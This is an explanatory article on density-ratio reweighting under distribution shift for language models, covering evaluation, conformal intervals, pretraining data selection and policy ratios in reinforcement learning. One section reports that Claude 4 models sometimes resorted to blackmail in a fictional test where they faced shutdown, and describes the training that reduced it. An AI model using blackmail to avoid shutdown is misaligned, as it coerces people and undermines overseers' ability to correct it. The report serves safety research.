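For example, suppose that types A and B from the original two-type example are two groups of customers who send identical messages to an assistant. The assistant is wrong for 10% of group A and 50% of group B, because different rules apply to them. The distribution of messages does not shift, so every weight is 1 and the estimated error rate is 18%, but the true rate in the target is 42%. Here σ is about 0.38, ν is 1, C_Y is about 0.42, C_D is 1.5 and ρ is 1. Their product is 0.24, which equals the error in the estimate. The usual checks would not detect this error, because equal weights give the largest possible effective sample size.

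Lin and colleagues tested the bound with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of high school competition problems. The targets were two modified versions from the MATH-Perturb dataset. One changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning required. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both, more so for the second.

The researchers also compared several ways of representing the problems, from word-category dictionaries to GPT-4.1 itself. Most gave an average squared weight close to 1 for the version with changed reasoning, so they detected almost no shift. GPT-4.1 detected a much larger shift and needed the smallest allowance for omitted variables. A better representation therefore reduces the omitted-variable problem, but only for information in the text.

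Lin and colleagues then trained models to minimise the estimated risk plus the bound. In an experiment with Amazon reviews, they generated labels from ten features and hid some of those features from the model. Their method's advantage over ordinary doubly robust training grew as the hidden features became more important. They also tested two natural shifts, one between sentences with positive and negative intent and one between comments on two social media sites. In both, a moderate allowance improved predictions, but too large a one made them worse. The best value of ρC_YC_D was about 0.8 for the sentences and 0.06 for the comments, so no single default value would have suited both. These training experiments used linear models and dictionary-based features, so they provide little direct evidence about fine-tuning a large language model.

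### Which training distribution to reweight

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses and learns from the scores they receive.

The weighted loss applies directly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, because both use fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a developer can weight the tasks, but the model generates the responses, which change as it learns. Correcting one stage with weights may not correct the final model, because each stage starts from what the model learned in earlier ones.

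*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that involved more than one stage of training. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario where they were about to be shut down. The researchers mainly blame a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, while the test had the model act on its own and use tools. They hypothesise that a model with too little relevant safety training falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

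The safety training therefore did not cover the test inputs. The pretraining data included similar situations, but often with the wrong outputs, because a story shows what a fictional AI might do rather than what an assistant should do. Giving those stories more weight could have made the behaviour worse, and reweighting the safety chats could not have added the missing situations. Anthropic instead broadened the training data by adding tool definitions to the safety chats and varying their instructions. This reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were not useful in the chats.

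### Transfer to unlike situations

Kutasov and colleagues also provide strong evidence that a model can do well outside its fine-tuning distribution. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests, and the rate fell only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens to about 1%.

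They then trained a model on chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these chats produced the same improvement, although the assistant in them took no actions and faced no dilemma of its own. This model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than models trained on imitations of the tests.

Weighting examples by their similarity to the tests would have favoured those that imitated the tests over the more useful advice chats. Reweighting theory does not predict the transfer from advice chats to the tests or guarantee that it will happen again. The content of the responses mattered a great deal. When the researchers omitted a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The researchers experimented mainly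 on two of Anthropic's smaller classes of model, and they acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

Broad pretraining makes transfer more plausible, because a new prompt often combines topics and skills that the model has already learned separately. Results from Ge and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues suggest that flexible models may also need less correction where the training data cover the target distribution.

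### Stable and narrow deployments

Recent traffic can be a good guide to near-future use, even for a general chatbot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations with an existing model, removed the last response and had a new model write a replacement. They graded the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those after release.

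For GPT-5.4, the researchers could separate the effect of changing traffic from other errors. Using conversations from GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4 changed the estimated rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest total error was a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Across three models, estimates from the older WildChat data were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent OpenAI traffic.

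Williams and colleagues had a sample of inputs close to the target and could grade the new model's responses, so they could make these estimates by calculating the share that misbehaved, without density ratios. They caution that usage changes with world events, seasons and new tools, and that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. A simulation of a million conversations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

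A narrower deployment should be easier to sample. A bank's assistant, for example, deals with a limited set of products, and the bank has its customers' messages to sample from. But *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes simulated tests of customer service agents at the bank Nubank, reports that the tool formats, examples and simulated customer profiles all needed continuing work to match the live system.

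### Questions to ask before reweighting

Reweighting is justified for a language model if the analyst can answer yes to all of these questions.

| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Are target labels too slow or expensive to collect in the numbers needed? | Label a random target sample and use it directly |
| Can the analyst sample real target inputs that will still be typical when the model is in use? | Monitor use and test on several plausible targets |
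| Will users ask for much the same things whichever model they get? | Run a live trial that assigns users at random |
| Do the labelled data include every important kind of target input? | Collect labels for the missing kinds |
| Does the text, with any context the operator adds, determine the right answer? | Add the missing context or relabel the data |
| Is there one fixed set of labelled examples to reweight? | Change the mixture of training tasks and measure the result |
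| Is the effective sample size large enough? | Use coarser categories or collect more labels |

Suppose a bank uses a language model to send customers' messages to the right department. It has 20,000 labelled messages from last year and an unlabelled sample from this month, in which questions about mortgages are three times as common. If the departments' responsibilities have not changed, the bank can reweight last year's messages to estimate this month's error rate. It could check the estimate by labelling a few hundred of this month's messages. If the bank has since opened an insurance department, last year's data contain no messages labelled for it, and the bank must label some insurance messages first.

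A general-purpose assistant usually fails several of the tests. Its users change, they bring harder requests to a better model, and many answers depend on the date or on facts that users leave out. A coding agent with new tools fails the coverage test even if its users and their requests stay the same. A tax adviser's assistant may pass every test until the tax rules change. After that, it can pass again if each prompt includes the current rules and the labelled examples include enough questions answered under them.

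## Uses of density ratios that remain practical with large models

Density ratios are easier to use with large models if the analyst chooses the target distribution or can compute both probabilities in the ratio. A hospital can list the medical questions on which it wants to compare chatbots, and a developer can supply samples of the text a model should learn from. In reinforcement learning, the developer's own models generate the data, so the developer can compute the probabilities. None of these uses requires predicting what users will ask, but each relies on some of the usual assumptions.

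### Re-estimating performance on a new mix of questions

Suppose judges compare two models' answers, and model 1 wins 60% of comparisons on coding questions and 40% on writing questions. If 80% of the judged questions are about coding and the rest are about writing, model 1 wins 56% overall. A company whose questions are 20% coding and 80% writing can reuse these judgements, without collecting new ones, by giving the coding comparisons a weight of 0.25 and the writing comparisons a weight of 4. The estimate of model 1's win rate then falls to 44%, so model 2 is the better choice for that company.

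When questions don't fall into a few known types, the analyst has to estimate the weights from the questions' text. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models, from Alpaca to GPT-4o, on 100 questions from each of five medical and biological topics. For each question and each pair of models, GPT-4 judged 100 times which answer was better. The paper then tested whether judgements on clinical knowledge questions could predict the results on other topics.

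They converted each question to an embedding of 256 numbers and reduced it to six with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They chose six by cross-validation. They then fitted a relative density ratio, which has an upper limit, to the reduced embeddings. Their estimator also includes a neural network that predicts each model's strength on a given question. The estimator uses the actual judgements to correct the network's errors, much like the doubly robust estimators described earlier.

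The reweighted results for clinical knowledge differed noticeably from the unweighted results and closely matched the actual results for college medicine. The same procedure failed for medical genetics. This may be because the genetics questions had a more distinct distribution in a plot of the embeddings, while the questions on clinical knowledge and college medicine occupied much the same region. An analyst could make this plot before collecting any judgements on the new topic.

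The assumption that p(y|x) is stable is plausible here, because the same models answered both sets of questions and the same judge compared the answers. It is less certain once each question is reduced to six numbers, since questions with similar numbers may differ in difficulty. Repeating each comparison 100 times makes the result for that question more precise, but the weights still apply to only 100 clinical questions, so the effective number of questions cannot exceed 100.

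Shi and colleagues tested reweighted evaluation on a natural shift over time in Chatbot Arena. They trained a score on verdicts from a panel of language models and estimated how well it would predict human preferences in later conversations. They had 2,816 early comparisons with human preferences, 3,590 from a middle period with the panel's verdicts, and 1,499 later ones whose human preferences they set aside. They estimated an AUC of 0.848 (95% confidence interval 0.814 to 0.881).

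When Shi and colleagues checked the later preferences, two fitted versions of the score had AUCs of 0.810 and 0.812. They treat this as supporting evidence and point out that the interval is for the score that unlimited panel data would produce, not for the fitted versions. Even so, the simpler estimates were closer to the observed values, at about 0.797 with no correction and 0.825 with a correction from the human labels alone. The full method did better on census data where the researchers created the shift by sampling people by age. It estimated an AUC of 0.866, compared with an observed 0.855 and an uncorrected estimate of 0.707.

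### Prediction intervals under covariate shift

Conformal prediction adds intervals to the predictions of any model, however large. The analyst sets aside labelled examples, called the calibration set, and calculates the absolute error of the model's prediction for each. If 90% of these errors are at most t, the prediction plus or minus t should contain about 90% of new outputs, a share called the interval's coverage. The coverage guarantee requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

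Suppose errors are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on type A inputs and from 0 to 4 on type B, and the calibration set is 80% A and 20% B. Then t is 2, because all of the A errors and half of the B errors, 90% in total, are at most 2. On a target that is 20% A and 80% B, the same intervals cover only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of outputs. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration error in proportion to its density ratio, which raises t to 3.5 and restores 90% coverage. This coverage is guaranteed only on average over the target, and the wider intervals cover all A outputs but only 87.5% of B outputs.

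For a new input x and a permitted error rate α, the exact rule picks the smallest t that satisfies

sum of wᵢ over calibration errors up to t ≥ (1 − α) × (sum of all wᵢ + w(x)).

Including w(x) allows for the chance that the new error is larger than every calibration error. If w(x) is too large, no t is big enough and the interval is infinite. With 100 calibration weights that average 1 and α = 0.1, this happens when w(x) exceeds 11.1. An infinite interval is useless as a prediction, but the analyst can take it as a warning that the calibration set contains too few inputs similar to x.

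Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this rule achieves the chosen coverage under covariate shift if the weights are exact. With estimated weights, the guarantee depends on their accuracy. Laghuvarapu and colleagues estimate them with KMM and leave w(x) out of the rule. They bound the resulting coverage error by the sum of a term for the remaining mismatch in kernel averages, a term for how well the kernel can represent the error distribution, and

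(5 + √(½ log(1/δ))) / √(effective sample size),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05 and an effective sample size of 100, this last term alone is 0.62. Reducing it to 0.05 would take an effective sample size of about 15,500, so the bound is a guide to what matters more than a usable guarantee.

Their selective version abstains where overlap is poor. It gives each target input a selection weight between 0 and 1, choosing these weights together with the calibration weights so that the two weighted samples match. It then keeps the target inputs with the highest selection weights, runs ordinary KMM again on those, and abstains on the rest.

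The researchers tested this on five datasets of small molecules, predicting properties such as toxicity. They used the 15% of molecules least like the rest as the target, and the selective version kept half of them. A stable p(y|x) is a reasonable assumption here, because the same physical laws apply to familiar and unfamiliar molecules. The table shows the average gap between intended and actual coverage, for intended levels from 50% to 90%.

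| Dataset | No weights | Logistic regression | KMM | Selective KMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutations) | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 0.409 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| BBB-Martins (entry to the brain) | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| HIV (activity against the virus) | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.087 | 0.013 |

The last column covers only the molecules that the selective version kept, which are the easier half to match, so part of its advantage comes from making predictions for fewer molecules. A drug company may accept this if it can test the others in the laboratory. Even after abstaining on half the target molecules, the method missed its intended coverage on BBB-Martins by an average of 21 percentage points.

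Without target labels, an analyst cannot observe a coverage failure directly, but can calculate two quantities from inputs alone: the mismatch in kernel averages, and one over the square root of the effective sample size. Laghuvarapu and colleagues found that the sum of the two ranked the methods in much the same order as their actual coverage errors.

### Selecting pretraining text

A developer who wants a model to do well on biomedical papers can choose pretraining documents that resemble them. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) introduced DSIR in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*. This method uses density ratios to decide which documents to keep. Resampling suits neural networks because it changes which examples the network sees, and Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples had a lasting effect but weighting them did not.

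DSIR has three steps:

1. Count the single words and pairs of adjacent words in a sample of target text and a sample of the raw collection. A hash function assigns each word or pair to one of 10,000 buckets, and the counts give each bucket's frequency in the two samples.
2. Give each raw document a weight by multiplying the ratio of target to raw frequency for every word and pair it contains.
3. Draw documents at random without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

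If a bucket is twice as common in the target, each entry in that bucket doubles a document's weight, so three entries multiply it by 2³ = 8. Drawing without replacement prevents a document with an enormous weight from appearing thousands of times, but the selection then matches the target only approximately. The method selected 100 million documents from the 1.6 billion examples in the Pile in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores.

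Xie and colleagues used the selected text to continue training RoBERTa, a small language model, for eight classification tasks in computer science, biomedicine, news and reviews. The table shows the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100.

| Text for further pretraining | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 82.20 |
| Random documents | 82.58 |
| Classifier with a noisy threshold, as for GPT-3 | 82.88 |
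| Resampling, ratio from logistic regression | 83.19 |
| Manual selection by experts | 83.46 |
| Documents with the highest classifier scores | 83.65 |
| DSIR | 83.76 |

Each average has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so DSIR's lead over random selection is probably real, but its lead over the experts and the top-scoring documents could be due to chance. The researchers also trained general models from scratch, with Wikipedia and books as the target. DSIR improved their results on GLUE, a set of language tests, by 2% to 2.5% over random selection and the noisy classifier.

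DSIR estimates two distributions and divides one by the other, contrary to Vapnik's principle. This works because the model of each distribution is simple, with 10,000 frequencies that can be estimated by counting over millions of words. Estimating a full density over documents would be infeasible.

The developer specifies the target, and the next words in each document serve as the outputs, so the method needs no separate labels. However, the raw collection must contain suitable documents, and the target sample must represent the eventual task. Xie and colleagues tested the second requirement by using text selected for one task to train a model for another. With the worst pairing for each task, F1 fell by 6% on average and by 30% at most. A developer can detect this failure by testing the trained model on the task.

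Later selection studies, including *DsDm* (2024) and *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025), use DSIR as a baseline. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) identifies a flaw in DSIR's weights. The logarithm of a document's weight is a sum of terms, one for each word or word pair, and in raw text these terms are negative on average. Longer documents therefore tend to have lower weights, so DSIR favours short documents whatever their subject. If the average term is −0.02, a typical document with 100 terms has a weight of about 0.14, and one with 1,000 terms has a weight of about two billionths.

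Averaging the terms instead of summing them reduces this effect. However, the 2026 paper attributes weaker results on LAMBADA, a benchmark outside the chosen target, to the word-pair score that both versions use. The bias probably mattered less in Xie and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa because the examples had a fixed length.

### Image–text models as ratio estimators

A developer can sometimes specify the target in a single sentence. CLIP is a model that learns to match images with their captions by giving each image i and text t an embedding, v_i and v_t. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, explain that this training also estimates a density ratio:

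p(i|t) / p(i) = exp(a v_i·v_t) / Z(t).

The left side is how much more common an image is among those that fit the text than among all images. On the right, a is a scaling factor that CLIP learns, and Z(t) is the same for every image, so it does not affect the images' relative weights. If the target is images that fit "A photo of pets", an existing CLIP model can supply the weights without any target images or further training.

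Uchiyama and colleagues used these weights to train new CLIP models on the CC12M dataset of captioned images, with one prompt each for food, pets and flowers. On a pet breed recognition test, weighting raised accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points and F1 by 3 to 7 points after four to six passes through the data.

The scaling factor in the original model was almost 100, but Uchiyama and colleagues reduced it to 10 because larger values caused numerical overflow. This is equivalent to raising the weights to a power of about 0.1, which flattens them. If one image's similarity to the prompt is 0.1 higher than another's, its weight is 22,000 times as large with the original factor but only 2.7 times as large with the reduced one. The researchers expect a larger factor to improve the results further. The earlier results on effective sample size suggest it would not, because a few images would then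 dominate the training.

The weights also depend on the existing model's training data. The model was trained on LAION, so its p(i) describes that dataset, but the correct denominator is the distribution of images in CC12M. The weights would be exact only if the two datasets had the same distribution of images and the prompt described the target perfectly. Looking at the images with the highest weights would reveal a badly chosen prompt.

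### Reusing data from an old policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives rewards. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. When the policy changes, the old data no longer follow the distribution that the current policy would produce, but collecting new data can be slow or expensive. Sugiyama and Kawanabe's book includes reusing old data among its applications. *Efficient Data Reuse in Value Function Approximation* (Hachiya, Akiyama and colleagues, 2009), which Sugiyama co-wrote, explains the method.

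The probability of a whole episode of N steps is

P(s₁) × Πₙ π(aₙ|sₙ) P(sₙ₊₁|sₙ, aₙ),

where P(s₁) is the probability of the starting state and P(sₙ₊₁|sₙ, aₙ) describes how the environment responds to an action. Neither depends on the policy, so both cancel when the analyst divides the probability under the new policy by the probability under the old one. The density ratio is then

Πₙ π_new(aₙ|sₙ) / π_old(aₙ|sₙ).

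Because the analyst knows both policies, they can calculate this ratio exactly, without a model of the environment. Covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) is stable, and the corresponding assumption here is that the environment responds to a given action in the same way as before. Overlap requires the old policy to give some probability to every action that the new one might take. Hachiya and colleagues ensure this by keeping some randomness in every policy.

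The remaining problem is variance, because the weight is a product of ratios over many steps. The error in estimating an action's value at step n does not depend on later actions, so the weight needs only the first n ratios. Hachiya and colleagues also flatten the weights by raising them to an exponent between 0 and 1, which they choose by importance-weighted cross-validation. In a simulated chain of ten states, the best exponent was 0.4 with 10 episodes and 0.7 with 30. With 50 episodes, the error tended to fall as the exponent approached 1. On a simulated pendulum swing-up task, choosing the exponent at each stage produced better policies than fixing it at 0 or 1.

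Hachiya, Peters and Sugiyama (2009) wrote that importance sampling was not yet actively used in real-world reinforcement learning because its estimates were unstable. Importance sampling has since become a standard part of training language models.

### The policy ratio in language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, called the prefix, and the action is the next token. Developers usually generate a batch of responses, score them and update the model several times before generating more. After the first update, the responses come from an older policy than the one being trained. The developer can compute each token's probability under both versions of the model, so the ratio doesn't have to be estimated.

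The full ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios. If each token is 1% more probable under the new model, the ratio for 1,000 tokens is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each is 1% less probable, the ratio is about 0.00004. Developers therefore use other weights. The table compares these weights for the 500th token of a 1,000-token response in which every token ratio is 1.01.

| Weight | How to calculate it | Value | As a correction |
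|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | The token's own ratio | 1.01 | Biased, low variance |
| Cumulative | Product of the ratios up to that token | 145 | Unbiased, high variance |
| Full sequence | Product of all the ratios | 21,000 | Unbiased, highest variance |
| Length-normalised | Full ratio to the power 1/1,000 | 1.01 | Biased, low variance |

The per-token weight is biased because it corrects the choice of each token but not the distribution of prefixes. Suppose the old model begins 50% of its answers with "Yes" and the new one begins 90% with it. Per-token weights correct the first token, but only half of the data for the second token come from answers that begin with "Yes". *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes cumulative weights, which remove this bias with less variance than the full ratio. These weights follow the same logic as the step-by-step weights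 in Hachiya and colleagues' 2009 paper, and they still grow exponentially with position.

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), combines per-token weights with clipping. It generates several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage A, which is positive if the response scored above the group's average. As *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) sets out, GRPO then maximises the average over tokens of

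min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where r is the token's ratio and the clip function limits it to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good response stops affecting the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a bad response stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping therefore limits how far the model moves from the one that generated the data.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses the length-normalised weight and clips whole responses instead of tokens. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) describes GSPO as typically more stable than GRPO, but notes that giving every token in a response the same weight obscures which tokens deserve credit. For a 1,000-token response, length normalisation raises the weight to the power 1/1,000, an extreme case of Shimodaira's flattening that removes almost all of the correction.

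This may explain the result of an experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025). The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using a version of GSPO, with and without the importance weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. They suggest that GSPO works because clipping keeps the updates small, and that the weights may be unnecessary.

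Policy ratios correct only for changes in the model's responses. They leave the mix of prompts unchanged, so they do not correct for a shift toward the prompts that future users might send.

### When generating and training software disagree

Even before the first update, the responses may come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained. Developers generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute updates with separate training software, such as FSDP. Both load the same parameters, but computers round at each step, so adding numbers in a different order can change the result. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao and colleagues reported in 2025 that the two programs gave different probabilities for the same tokens.

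*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference between the two programs' probabilities in a batch was small, but the largest could reach 1.0, the maximum possible. At some positions, the two programs assigned the highest probability to different tokens.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the correction into two ratios. The update ratio compares the new model with the old one, both in the training software. The mismatch ratio compares the old model in the training software with the same model in the generating software. Their product corrects for both the model update and the software difference at a given token, but again not for the change in the distribution of prefixes.

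Some mismatch ratios are very large, so developers limit them. Yao and colleagues introduced truncation, described earlier, for this problem. Masked importance sampling gives a weight of 0 to any token whose ratio exceeds the cap. With a cap of 2, a token with a ratio of 50 gets a weight of 2 under truncation and 0 under masking. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that changing the learning rate during training can fix the instability instead.

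Weights are the wrong remedy for some mismatches. Many systems generate text with top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, for example those that together have 90% of the probability. In that case, the software draws each allowed token 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as often as the model's own probability implies. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch* recommends reporting the probabilities that the software sampled from. It also recommends passing the original tokens to the training software, because converting the text back into tokens can split it differently.

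Top-p sampling also breaks overlap, because the excluded tokens never appear in the data. If the software reports the probabilities it actually sampled from, the mismatch ratios average about 0.9 instead of 1, because the excluded tokens had about a tenth of the original probability. If it reports the probabilities from before tokens were excluded, the ratios average about 1 and the problem doesn't show in the average. A developer should therefore check how the software samples tokens and reports their probabilities before relying on the average ratio. The developer should also monitor the largest ratios, because a few extreme tokens hardly change the average.
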